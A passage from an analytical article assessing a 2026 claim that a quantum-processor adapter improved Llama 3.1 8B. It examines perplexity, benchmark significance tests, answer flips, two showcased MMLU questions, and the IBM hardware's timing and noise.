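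Experiments by Veličković and colleagues show how this happens. One string is all zeros, and the other is the same except for a one at the end. As the strings get longer, the model gets worse at telling them apart and is more likely to miss the final digit. The mistake barely changes the average because all the other digits are right. The researchers saw this in a small model they trained for the purpose and, less clearly, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The proof makes some technical assumptions and has no direct bearing on Llama's 1.4%. Still, WikiText perplexity has the same weakness as a guide to factual accuracy, because the one word that makes a statement true or false contributes very little to the average over a long article.

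The most relevant evidence comes from pruned copies of Llama itself, in which some weights have been set to zero. *The Sparsity Whisperer* reports that the unpruned, non-Instruct Llama 3.1 8B has a perplexity of 5.84 and an average accuracy of 61.5% over six benchmarks. Of six methods that each zeroed two of every four weights, the best gave a perplexity of 10.18 and an average accuracy of 42.2%, and the worst gave 765 and 32.8%. The six methods ranked in the same order on both measures.

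When models are pruned by different amounts, the one with lower perplexity isn't always more accurate. A version with half its weights removed by a crude method had a perplexity of about 151 and an average accuracy of 38.7%. Another version had a perplexity of only 16.7 but scored 38.4%.

Small differences in perplexity are even less informative. The best two of the six methods had perplexities of 11.19 and 10.18, a difference of 9%. The better one's average accuracy was only 0.6 percentage points higher, and most of that came from HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks a model to choose the likeliest ending for a passage. The two were level on WinoGrande. These models are badly damaged, and the relationship may differ for an intact one. But if a 9% fall in perplexity raises accuracy by about half a percentage point, a 1.4% fall would probably raise it by less than a tenth of a point, which is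 too little to detect on benchmarks of a few thousand questions.

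## Did accuracy rise across whole benchmarks?

Accuracy did not rise measurably. Aizpurua and colleagues give Llama's scores on three benchmarks, with and without the adapter. The scores differ by less than half a percentage point on two benchmarks and are identical on the third. The team publish no error bars or question-by-question results, so readers can't check whether the small differences are real.

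### What the tests ask

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU to test knowledge that models pick up from their training text. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, labelled A to D. The software takes the letter that the model rates most probable as the next token, so the model doesn't write out an answer.

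Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and experts would score about 90%, an estimate that Hendrycks and colleagues based partly on educated guesses. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested models, they often showed them up to five solved questions before each new one. The Llama team showed none, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with published results that use solved questions.

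BoolQ tests reading with yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019). For example, "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?" is paired with a paragraph about the Great Storm of 1987. Always answering "yes" scores about 62%. Human annotators scored 90% on a sample that the researchers checked carefully.

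HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a short description, such as one of a woman chasing a dog she wants to bathe. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) draws its real endings from video captions and how-to articles. A language model wrote the wrong ones, and the researchers kept those that other models had trouble telling from real endings. People answer over 95% of the questions correctly. The software scores a model by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each whole ending, adjusted for length because longer endings tend to be less probable.

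### The scores

| Test | Questions | Scores | Difference | In questions | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 69.5% and 69.3% | 0.2 points | About 28 | 0.4 points |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 82.4% and 82.0% | 0.4 points | About 13 | 0.7 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.4% and 70.4% | 0.0 points | At most 10 | 0.5 points |

Hendrycks and colleagues count 14,079 questions in the MMLU test set, but the version in general use has 14,042, according to the documentation of EvalScope, a testing package. For BoolQ, Hugging Face lists 3,270 validation questions, and the BoolQ example in the lm-evaluation-harness guide *your first task* uses that set. The team rounded its scores, so the question counts in the table are approximate. On MMLU, the true difference could be from 14 to 42 questions.

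The team report the MMLU result as "69.5% vs. 69.3%" without saying which score belongs to which model. The natural reading puts the adapted model first, as they do elsewhere in the paper when comparing the small model's BoolQ scores. If the order were reversed, the adapter would have lost 0.2 points on MMLU and 0.4 on BoolQ. That is unlikely, but readers shouldn't have to guess the order to interpret such a small difference.

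The team also list LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA (general knowledge) in their panel, but they give no Llama scores for these tests. They say accuracy stayed within one percentage point on "knowledge benchmarks", which may not include GSM8K. Their methods section lists perplexity, not accuracy, as the measure for LAMBADA.

GSM8K is the most unfortunate omission because its problems require a model to get several steps right in a row, which gives a small disturbance more chances to cause a mistake. The team also reports that a version with 192 adapters got worse at reasoning tests, so it would be useful to know whether the version with one adapter had a milder form of the same problem.

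### How much could be chance?

The standard error of a score shows how much it would typically vary if the test had contained different questions of the same kind. For a model that gets a fraction p of n questions right, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of an MMLU score is √(0.694 × 0.306/14,042), or about 0.39 percentage points. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(0.39² + 0.39²), or about 0.55 points. A 95% interval for the difference would then extend about 1.1 points either way on MMLU and about 1.9 points on BoolQ. The reported differences are far smaller than these margins.

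But the two models answered the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question in such cases, because many of the same questions are usually easy or hard for both. As with the WikiText passages, much of the variation then cancels, especially since the adapted Llama is almost the same as the base model.

McNemar's test is the usual paired method for right-or-wrong answers. It uses only the flips, the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. A fix is a flip from wrong to right after the model is changed, and a break is a flip from right to wrong. If the change made no difference to the model's accuracy, fixes and breaks would be equally likely.

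*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 questions. Both methods get the same 7 right and the same 4 wrong. On the other 9, the second method corrects 8 of the first method's errors and gets 1 question wrong that the first got right. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 in nine fair coin tosses is 20/512, or 3.9%. This is just below the usual 5% threshold, so the improvement counts as statistically significant.

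With more flips, it is easier to use an approximation, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives as

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of fixes and breaks (in either order). A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the example, it is (7 − 1)²/9, or 4.0.

If the adapted Llama model has the higher MMLU score, it fixed about 28 more of the base model's wrong answers than it introduced new errors. The result depends on the total number of answers that changed between right and wrong, which is unknown.

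| Fixes | Breaks | Flips as a share of all questions | χ² | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36 | 0.7% | 7.3 | 0.7% |
| 108 | 80 | 1.3% | 3.9 | 4.9% |
| 320 | 292 | 4.4% | 1.2 | 28% |

All of these rows show the same 0.2-point gain, which would be statistically significant only if the adapter flipped fewer than about 190 of the 14,042 answers between right and wrong. On BoolQ, a gain of 13 questions would be significant only with 37 or fewer flips.

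The closest evidence on how many flips to expect comes from quantization. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared quantized models with the originals and found that many answers changed even when the overall score hardly moved. With one common 8-bit method, five older chat models changed between 1.6% and 4.7% of their correct MMLU answers. If the adapter broke 3% of Llama's correct answers, that would be about 290 breaks, roughly the bottom row of the table. But another 8-bit method caused very few flips, and the adapter changes the input to only one of 224 weight tables, so the true number could be above or below 190.

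Dutta and colleagues also explain why fixes and breaks nearly cancel. Models usually prefer their correct answers by a wider margin than their wrong ones. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the gap in probability between the top two options averaged 0.72 when the model was right and 0.49 when it was wrong. Wrong answers are therefore easier to change, which largely offsets the fact that only some of them change to the correct option. Even a random change that adds no knowledge will correct some of a model's mistakes.

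*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two models of about Llama's size whose HellaSwag scores differed by 0.46 points. One model alone got 295 questions right, and the other alone got 249. The approximate version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 4.9% and the exact version gave 5.4%, on either side of the usual 5% threshold for significance. The gap was more than twice the one reported for Llama on MMLU, but two unrelated models disagree much more often than a model and its adapted copy, which makes a gap of a given size harder to distinguish from chance.

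Kotawala also gives a formula for how many questions a test needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Detecting a true gain of 0.2 points takes about 20,000 questions if 1% of answers flip, and about 85,000 if 4.4% flip. Both are more than MMLU has, so even if the adapter did raise accuracy by 0.2 points, MMLU would probably be too small to show it reliably. The gain estimated earlier from perplexity, less than a tenth of a point, would be even harder to detect.

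The team could clear up much of this by publishing the number of fixes and breaks on each benchmark. Anyone who runs both models with per-question logging can count them. Kotawala worked from question-level results that other people had produced with the same lm-evaluation-harness. A breakdown by subject would also help. If most of the fixes were in a few subjects, the standard statistical test would overstate how secure the gain was, because it treats every question as independent.

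### BoolQ and the adapter's training

BoolQ shows the largest difference, but it is also the test the adapter was trained for most directly. BoolQ's training questions made up 1% of the adapter's training text. The team doesn't report training on the validation questions, and using the training set is legitimate because Clark and colleagues made it for that purpose. Still, a gain on BoolQ could partly reflect training on similar questions rather than a broader improvement.

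BoolQ has 9,427 training questions, and a typical question with its paragraph is a little under 120 tokens, so the whole set is about a million tokens. One percent of two billion tokens is 20 million. If the team's percentages refer to tokens, the adapter went through the BoolQ training questions roughly 10 to 20 times.

That much practice could help without making the model better at reading. It might teach the model that a question after a Wikipedia paragraph should be answered "yes" or "no". It might also make the model slightly more likely to answer "yes", which is correct more than half the time. Either change could easily account for 13 extra correct answers, especially since the base model saw no worked examples during the test. To separate the effects, the team could train another adapter on the same text without BoolQ. They could also check whether "yes" was the correct answer to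 most of the questions that only the new model got right.

MMLU isn't on the list of training sources, so its result doesn't have this problem. Web pages and Wikipedia cover many of the same subjects, and a small gain in knowledge would be unsurprising after two billion tokens of educational text. But the adapter is too small to store many new facts, so it more likely changes how readily Llama uses information it already has.

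### What a score of 69% means in 2026

MMLU was hard when it appeared. GPT-3, then one of the largest language models at 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%. By mid-2024 the best models scored about 88%, close to the estimate for human experts, and scores have since levelled off at around 90%. Developers now compare leading models on harder tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question set released in 2025.

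Part of the remaining 10% comes from errors in the benchmark itself. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Some have the wrong answer in the key, some have several right answers or none, and others refer to missing information, such as an econometrics question that asks about "equation 16" without giving the equation. Virology had the highest error rate, at 57% of the questions checked.

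These mistakes can change how models compare. On the virology questions, the largest Llama 3.1 model ranked 16th when Gema and colleagues counted every question, but tied for first when they counted only those without errors. An error rate of 6.49% means about 900 faulty questions across the full test, over thirty times the net difference between the base and adapted Llama. Most of the effect should cancel because both models were tested on the same questions. But if a model switches to an answer that the key wrongly marks as correct, the software still counts that as a fix.

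A score of 69% is respectable for an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024. It is twice what the untrained online workers got and about 20 points below that year's leading models. The base model still got about 4,300 MMLU questions wrong, so the flat result can't be explained by the test being too easy. Those wrong answers include the two science questions whose corrections the team published.

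## What do the two corrected science questions show?

Both questions are very short multiple-choice items from MMLU. The astronomy question is "Which of the jovian planets have rings?", and the options are Neptune (A), Uranus (B), Saturn (C) and "all of the above" (D). The jovian planets are the giants Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. All four have rings, so the answer is D. The base model chose Saturn (C) and the adapted model chose D.

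The biology question begins "Gene flow between populations results in:" and has four options. Gene flow is the movement of alleles (variants of a gene) from one population to another, usually because individuals migrate.

- A: increase in genetic homogeneity (the official answer, which the adapted model chose)
- B: increase in deleterious mutations, meaning harmful ones
- C: increased speciation likelihood, meaning that new species are more likely to form
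- D: disruption of Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium (the base model's choice)

### Are these expert-level questions?

Aizpurua and colleagues describe MMLU as a test of expert-level scientific knowledge, and say the two corrections require "long-range contextual reasoning rather than simple recall". MMLU has some expert-level questions, including those from medical licensing practice material, but the two corrected questions are much easier. The biology question comes from a part of MMLU labelled "college biology", and a keen schoolchild might be able to answer the astronomy question. Its wording also lets anyone who knows that two of the listed planets have rings rule out A, B and C.

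The claim about long-range reasoning is harder to defend. The phrase normally means connecting pieces of information that are far apart in a long text, and these questions are seven and six words long. The astronomy question requires only simple recall. The biology question might take one step of inference for a student who remembers what gene flow is but not what it does. Pearson's *Evaluate this statement*, a study page for the general textbook *Biological Science*, includes an exercise on nearly the same fact in the chapter on speciation. Students judge whether gene flow increases the genetic divergence of populations (it reduces divergence).

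The astronomy correction might not come from knowledge of planets. A slight shift towards choosing "all of the above" would have the same effect, and would cause mistakes on other questions. Dutta and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models favour certain options in multiple-choice tests. The team could check this by changing the order of the options, or by asking both models whether Neptune has rings.

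### Was the base model's biology answer wrong?

Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium is the standard baseline in population genetics. In a large population with random mating and no migration, mutation or natural selection, allele frequencies stay the same from one generation to the next. If a gene has two alleles with frequencies p and q, the fraction of the population that carries one copy of each is 2pq.

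Gene flow is migration, so it breaks one of the conditions. A Macmillan biology textbook gives the example of two islands, one with white rabbits and one with black rabbits. If someone builds a bridge between them, rabbits cross in both directions and the allele frequencies on the two islands gradually become the same. In an example on a University of Maryland slide, an allele starts at frequencies of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in four populations of equal size. After thorough gene flow, its frequency is 0.55 in all four.

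The official answer and the base model's answer both describe this example correctly. The four populations have become alike, which is option A. The frequency in the first population has also dropped from 0.7 to 0.55, and at Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium it wouldn't have changed.

The share of individuals with one copy of each allele can also differ from the baseline. Suppose the populations at 0.7 and 0.4 merge in equal numbers. Before they interbreed, 45% of the individuals carry both alleles, which is the average of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6. The Hardy–Weinberg formula for the merged population gives 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5%.

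Option A is still the better answer, because one generation of random mating restores the Hardy–Weinberg proportions once migration stops, while the populations remain alike. But option A is also ambiguous, because gene flow can increase variation within each population. For example, the island of white rabbits now has black ones as well. JoVE's teaching page *Gene Flow* explains that a low rate of gene flow adds diversity to a population, and a high rate makes populations more homogeneous.

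Answer D could reasonably be marked correct too. This wouldn't be unusual, since Gema and colleagues found other MMLU questions with more than one correct answer. The adapted model switched from a true statement to the one in the answer key, which is rather weak evidence that it has become better at biology.

### How often did each model answer correctly?

The software usually picks each token of an answer at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the likelier tokens. At temperature T, it changes the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to

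new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.2, the exponent is 5, which magnifies any lead, so two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at 88% and 12%. At 0.7, they end up at 64% and 36%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token.

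To rule out that the corrections were an artefact of greedy decoding, Aizpurua and colleagues generated 20 answers to each question from each model at three temperatures.

| Question | Temperature | Adapted model right | Base model right | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 0.2 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.00007 |
| Astronomy | 0.7 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.20 |
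| Astronomy | 1.0 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.20 |
| Biology | 0.2 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0.00001 |
| Biology | 0.7 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.19 |
| Biology | 1.0 | 9 of 20 (45%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0.51 |

The team did not publish the last column, which comes from applying Fisher's exact test to their percentages. This test suits small samples because it counts possible outcomes directly instead of using an approximation. In the top row, 23 of the 40 answers are right. If the models were equally good, any division of those 23 right answers between them would be a matter of luck, and the chance of exactly 18 and 5 would be

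C(20,18) × C(20,5) / C(40,23) = 0.00003

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding the chances of all the divisions at least as uneven, in either direction, gives 0.00007.

At a temperature of 0.2, the adapter clearly makes a difference on both questions. At 0.7 and 1.0, none of the four differences is statistically significant on its own.

The advantage may still hold at higher temperatures. All four differences favour the adapted model, which gave 43 right answers out of 80 in total, against 25 out of 80 for the base model. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The main problem is that 20 answers per model are too few for each comparison. Detecting a true difference between 60% and 35% four times out of five takes 60 to 70 answers from each model, which an ordinary computer could easily produce.

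The team's statement that the wins "survive temperature ablation" is fair if it means only that the adapted model stayed ahead, not that each temperature confirmed the result. The evidence is weakest at the higher temperatures, which matter more for the team's purpose because sampling at 0.2 is already close to greedy decoding.

In its announcement, Multiverse Computing made the stronger claim that the wins "remained consistent" across temperatures. But at a temperature of 1.0, the adapted model got the biology question wrong more often than right.

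The base model also got both questions right some of the time. It scored 25% to 35% on the astronomy question, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing, so its right answers there may not reflect much knowledge. Still, the change looks less dramatic than it did in Live Science, where Aizpurua said that "you add something quantum and suddenly it answers correctly". The adapter made right answers more frequent, but how much more depends heavily on the temperature.

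A fairly modest change in the model's probabilities, moving the right answer from slightly behind to slightly ahead, could produce the large gap at temperature 0.2. Suppose there were only two possible answers, and the base model gave the right one a probability of 35% and the adapted model gave it 60%, as in the astronomy results at temperature 1. At 0.2, the formula turns these into 4% and 88%. The real gap was a little smaller, and the real calculation is more complicated because an answer can contain many tokens.

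### How the team chose the examples

Aizpurua and colleagues looked for MMLU questions that the adapted model answered correctly and the base model didn't, and published two that they call representative. Asking those two again can confirm that the adapter changed the answers, but can't show how many other questions the adapted model now gets wrong.

The enhanced model almost certainly gets some questions wrong that the base model got right, since even small changes to a model usually flip answers in both directions. Dutta and colleagues tested a version of the chat model Yi 6B with its numbers rounded to 8 bits. Its MMLU accuracy changed by 0.00 points, but 3.62% of its answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right. That is about 250 questions that only the rounded model got right and about as many that only the original got right. Someone could have presented any of the first 250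 as an improvement, even though overall accuracy had not changed.

In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) tested two 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,530 MMLU questions. Their test is closer to the May experiment, though they used the model without instruction training, and its accuracy was only about 32%.

| Model and change | Test | Change in accuracy | Flips |
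|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B chat, 8 bits | MMLU | 0.00 points | 3.6% |
| Llama 2 13B chat, 4 bits (AWQ method) | MMLU | −0.15 points | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4 bits throughout | MMLU, 1,530 questions | 0.0 points | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mostly 4 bits | MMLU, 1,530 questions | +0.1 points | 2.5% |
| Cohere's R+ model, 8 bits | GSM8K | 0.00 points | 12.4% |

The first two rows and the last come from Dutta and colleagues. The last row is the most striking because accuracy did not change even though about one in eight answers flipped. GSM8K is one of the tests for which the May paper gives no Llama score.

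*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), the largest survey of flips, covers 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median share of flipped answers was 12%, about five times the median change in accuracy. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, compressing a 7-billion-parameter model corrected 34 wrong answers and made 34 right answers wrong on an MMLU subject with 198 questions.

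Many of those comparisons involve older models and cruder compression. For newer compressed versions of Llama 3.1, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, Singh found a median flip rate of 4.8%. At that rate, the adapter would have fixed roughly 350 MMLU answers and broken 320, close to the earlier estimate from older chat models. Even at a quarter of that rate, it would have broken about 70.

Two differences suggest that the adapter makes fewer correct answers wrong than compression does. It alters the input to only one table of weights, and the team trained it to improve the model's predictions, whereas the rounding errors from compression aren't designed to improve them. But training on general text doesn't ensure that every changed exam answer is an improvement, and the benchmark scores barely moved, which suggests that the adapter corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

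Small changes can flip answers because some choices are nearly tied. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 altered copies of 19 models with the originals and counted how often the most probable next token changed. The alterations, which included several kinds of compression and random noise, all changed about the same number of choices for the same overall shift in probabilities. Where the top two tokens were close, the alterations narrowed the gap about as often as they widened it (the median share was 50.4%).

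Felicio measured changes in tokens, which don't always change whether an answer is right. But the results fit the two published questions rather well. The base model sometimes gave the right answer already, and a small adjustment was enough to make that answer more common. There should be many other near-ties among the 14,042 questions, and some of those answers will have changed from right to wrong. Someone with the full list of changes could probably pick two of those and argue just as convincingly that the quantum component made Llama worse at science.

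## What ran on the quantum processor, and what did it add?

When the team ran the adapted model on IBM's hardware, the quantum processor did roughly two millionths of the arithmetic but took nearly all of the running time. On an ordinary computer, the adapter's 1,024 rotations take about 16,000 multiplications per token, compared with about eight billion for the rest of Llama.

### One block on the hardware

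The slice from the earlier worked example, (3, −0.5, 2, 1), has length 3.775. Scaled to length one, it becomes (0.795, −0.132, 0.530, 0.265). Software on an ordinary computer works out a short sequence of operations, called gates, that takes two qubits from 00 to a state with these amplitudes. It then adds a gate for the trained rotation.

IBM's chip can perform only a few kinds of gate, so a compiler translates the circuit into 24 gates of those kinds. Three are CZ gates, the only kind in the circuit that links the two qubits. Standard constructions need one CZ gate to load four real numbers and two to rotate them. Qubits on this processor lose their state after around 200 microseconds, and the team say the circuit finishes well before then.

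After the rotation, the amplitudes are about (0.805, 0.028, 0.530, 0.265). The processor measures both qubits, gets one of the four readings, and starts again, 8,192 times in all. For each reading, the software then calculates

output = √(count / 8,192) × original sign × length

Suppose the counts are 5,290, 9, 2,310 and 583. The formula turns them into (3.034, −0.125, 2.005, 1.007), while an exact calculation with the same sign rule gives (3.040, −0.104, 2, 1). Another 8,192 shots would give slightly different numbers. The typical size of this shot noise is

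standard error ≈ (length / 2) × √((1 − p) / 8,192)

where p is the probability of the reading.

| Exact size | Probability | Expected count | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.040 | 64.8% | 5,311 | 0.012 |
| 0.104 | 0.08% | 6 | 0.021 |
| 2.000 | 28.1% | 2,300 | 0.018 |
| 1.000 | 7.0% | 575 | 0.020 |

So shot noise alone gives a typical error of up to about 0.02 per number. That is under 1% of the largest number but 20% of the smallest. Halving the error would take four times as many shots.

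The processor also makes errors of its own, which can matter more. It misreads a qubit about 0.7% of the time, recording a 0 as a 1 or the reverse. In the example, about 5,300 shots should read 00, but roughly 36 of them will be misread as 01, the reading that represents the second number. About four shots that should read 11 will also be misread as 01. These errors raise the count for 01 from six to about 46, so the software calculates the second number as 0.28 instead of 0.10.

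More shots wouldn't fix this, because the misreadings push the result in the same direction every time. Software can partly correct for them, but the team describes no such correction for the Llama runs. The problem mainly affects small numbers next to large ones, and those small numbers are also the most likely to get the wrong sign.

### Sixty-four blocks at a time

Each block needs only two qubits, and the chip has 156. IBM Quantum's *Processor types* describes the qubit layout as a heavy-hexagonal lattice, a honeycomb pattern in which each qubit connects to at most three others. A CZ gate works only between connected qubits, so the team's software picks 64 connected pairs that don't overlap and puts a different block on each. All 64 blocks run in the same shot. For each block's result, the software reads the two bits from its pair and ignores the other 126.

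This packing reduces 1,024 small circuits to 16 large ones per token. A large circuit takes only slightly longer to run than a small one, at 23 steps deep instead of 19, because the pairs run side by side. Using every qubit on the chip would fit at most 78 pairs per circuit and still require 14 circuits per token, so further packing would gain little on this processor.

The team reports that one two-qubit circuit takes about four seconds at 8,192 shots. That agrees with the formula in IBM Quantum's *Workload usage*, which allows about two seconds of overhead per job and a 250-microsecond pause before each shot. The pauses add about another two seconds. At four seconds per circuit, running all 1,024 blocks separately would take more than an hour per token, while 16 packed circuits should take about a minute.

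In practice, the first token took 3 minutes and 6 seconds, or nearly 12 seconds per packed circuit. The extra two minutes probably went on compiling circuits, sending them to the machine and collecting the results. The software has to prepare new circuits for every token because the numbers loaded into them change each time. It also can't prepare the circuits for the next token of an answer until the model has generated the current one.

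The 264-minute run described earlier averaged 3 minutes 11 seconds for each of its 83 tokens. The team's count includes the question and the chat template (the standard text that marks where each turn begins and ends) as well as the model's answer, because the adapter has to process all of them. A multiple-choice question with four options can easily take up half of that total. An ordinary graphics card would do the whole job in a few seconds.

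Multiverse Computing said in its announcement that each answer required thousands of circuits. That is a fair description, though it understates the number if the small circuits are counted separately, since 83 tokens need about 85,000 of them.

### Could the perplexity test have run on the processor?

The timings also imply that the team measured perplexity on an ordinary computer, as the paper's methods section says. The announcement conflicts with the methods section on this point.

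The WikiText test set contains 245,569 words and punctuation marks, according to Salesforce's *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset*. The larger and smaller versions of WikiText share this test set, so the count applies whichever one the team used. If each word and mark were a single token, the test would need about 3.9 million packed circuits, which would take about 540 days at the speed of the 83-token run. Llama splits some words into several tokens, so the full test would take longer.

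The Basque Country's quantum computer began operating on 14 October 2025, according to the Basque Government's news release *El ordenador cuántico de Euskadi cumple su primer año* (2026). The paper went online only 205 days later.

A perplexity test could run somewhat faster than a conversation, because the whole text is known in advance and the software could prepare the circuits in bulk. But the pauses between shots would still add up to about three months, even with no other delays, and the team would have needed exclusive use of the processor throughout. The Basque Government reports that the machine supported 64 research projects in its first year and ran at about half of its capacity on average.

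Amoussou and colleagues at the company later made the same point about a different model, writing in November that measuring perplexity through this processor was "out of reach by a wide margin". Their module needs only three circuits per token, but they estimated that measuring it on WikiText would still take about a million submissions, or nearly three years at roughly a minute and a half each.

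The adapter lowered perplexity when an ordinary computer ran it, and the quantum processor ran the whole adapter when the model answered questions. The announcement probably merged these two facts. The sentence that joins them is wrong and makes the quantum processor sound responsible for the improvement, but the company correctly lists them as separate items in the summary at the end.

### How much harm do the errors do?

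Since a real test was impractical, the team simulated the processor's errors on an ordinary computer. The error rates came from the processor and were about 0.02% for the main single-qubit gate, 0.18% for a CZ gate and 0.7% for reading a qubit. In the simulation, each gate had a small chance of completely scrambling the state of its qubits, and the software then added misreadings and shot noise.

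The simulated errors raised the adapted Llama's perplexity from 8.752 to 8.759, which cancelled about 6% of the adapter's gain. Mistakes like the one in the worked example seem to do little harm, which makes sense because they affect the input to just one of Llama's 224 weight tables.

The real loss could be larger, because the simulation includes only some of the errors that can occur on a quantum processor. For example, it omits crosstalk, in which operations on one pair of qubits disturb a neighbouring pair. Some crosstalk is likely with 64 pairs running at once. The team checked their simulation against FakeFez, IBM's software simulator of another processor of the same type. This is a useful check on the programming, but it can't reveal the effects of errors that both simulations leave out.

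Amoussou and colleagues compared the same processor's output with an exact calculation, using the circuits from their November module. The measured values, which can range from −1 to 1, differed from the exact ones by 0.051 to 0.054 on average. Shot noise would account for only about 0.009. A simulation based on the processor's calibration data predicted an average error of 0.015, but the actual error was about three and a half times as large. The simulation also predicted poorly which values would be furthest off.

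Those circuits were much harder to run than the Llama adapter's because each used eight qubits and 28 two-qubit gates, while a Llama block used two qubits and three such gates. Aizpurua told Live Science that keeping the adapters small matters because bigger circuits are noisier. The May simulation is therefore probably more accurate than the November one, but the November result is a good reason to be cautious about how small the reported loss is.

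If the errors on the real processor were also three and a half times as large as in the May simulation, the damage to perplexity would be more than the simulated 0.007. As a rough estimate, it would be about 0.025 if it grew in proportion to the errors, or about 0.09 if it grew with their square, as it often does for random noise. The adapter's gain is 0.125, so some of it would remain in either case, but most of it would be lost in the second.

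The paper's noise figures for SmolLM2, the small compressed model, are less reassuring. With adapters on all 210 of its projections, the team report a perplexity of 34.68 without noise and 34.92 with it, and give the difference as 0.02. The actual difference is 0.24, so at least one of the three figures is wrong. Elsewhere, the paper gives a noisy perplexity of 45.50 for the same arrangement of two-qubit blocks, far worse than the 35.31 the model scored with no adapter. That result used only 1,024 shots, which may explain much of the gap between it and 34.92.

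Llama has one adapter instead of 210, so errors have much less opportunity to build up. But the small model's results suggest that a design with many adapters would need far more care with noise, and probably more shots, than the single-adapter design the team ran on the processor.

### What the processor contributed

The quantum processor reproduced the classical calculation with small errors, so any improvement in Llama's predictions should come from the adapter, not the hardware.

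The repeated trials of the two science questions probably support this. The team generated 120 answers from the adapted model. If each had taken as long as the 264-minute run, the set would have required 22 days of continuous use of the quantum processor. Reusing the results for the question itself would have saved some of that time, but an ordinary computer could have produced all 120 answers within minutes. If the team used an ordinary computer, the adapted model also answered both questions correctly much of the time without the quantum processor, and the corrections would not be due to the quantum hardware.

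A more direct test would be to run the adapter both ways on the same text and compare each version's top-ranked next token. Amoussou and colleagues ran a similar test on their November module, using two prompts and generating 15 tokens for each. With the module on the quantum processor, the model agreed with the unmodified model's first choice at all 15 positions on one prompt and at 13 on the other. The exact, noiseless version of the module had the same scores on both prompts. This was a small test of a different design, but the result is what one would expect if the processor simply did the same calculation less precisely.

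The team present the run as a demonstration of feasibility and disclaim any computational advantage, and Multiverse Computing repeats that disclaimer in its announcement. The run mostly showed that the engineering worked. The software could pass numbers back and forth between a large language model and a quantum processor for more than four hours, and the model still produced sensible text. This could have failed, so the result is reasonable to publish.

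Running the adapter on the quantum processor saved no memory. The adapter's 6,144 parameters are stored in classical memory, and the software reads them from there to build the circuits for each token. The qubits hold a block's numbers for only a tiny fraction of a second before measurement destroys the state. This weakens the announcement's explanation of why the quantum hardware matters. The company says ordinary language models must keep every parameter in classical memory, and it presents quantum hardware as a different way to represent information.

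The team compare their result to a 2001 experiment that used a quantum computer to factor 15 into 3 and 5. Factoring 15 is easy without a quantum computer, but the experiment showed that a physical machine could carry out Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring. The comparison fairly describes how modest the May calculation was. But physicists already had strong theoretical reasons to expect Shor's algorithm to beat the known classical methods on large numbers. There is no comparable theoretical result for adapters in language models, so a successful small demonstration is much weaker evidence that a larger one would be useful.

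## Did the gain come from the quantum circuit or from extra training?

The gain more likely came from extra training than from the quantum circuit. The adapted model contains 1,024 small rotations that a quantum processor can run, and the team trained those rotations on two billion tokens of text. The base model has neither the rotations nor the extra training. To separate the two explanations, the team would need a control model with the same extra training and about the same number of new parameters, but no rotations. They report no such control for Llama.

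The cause matters because the improvement is so small. Live Science quoted a passage of the paper in which the team wrote that the perplexity improvements are significant not for their size but for "the fact that they exist at all". If an ordinary adapter would have produced the same improvements, they are not evidence in favour of quantum circuits.

An ordinary computer produced the 8.752, so any quantum explanation of the gain must lie in the adapter's design. Perhaps rotations that fit on two qubits use 6,144 parameters more effectively than the alternatives.

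### What extra training could do by itself

The training text included about 440 million tokens of Wikipedia, which could have helped with the WikiText test in two ways.

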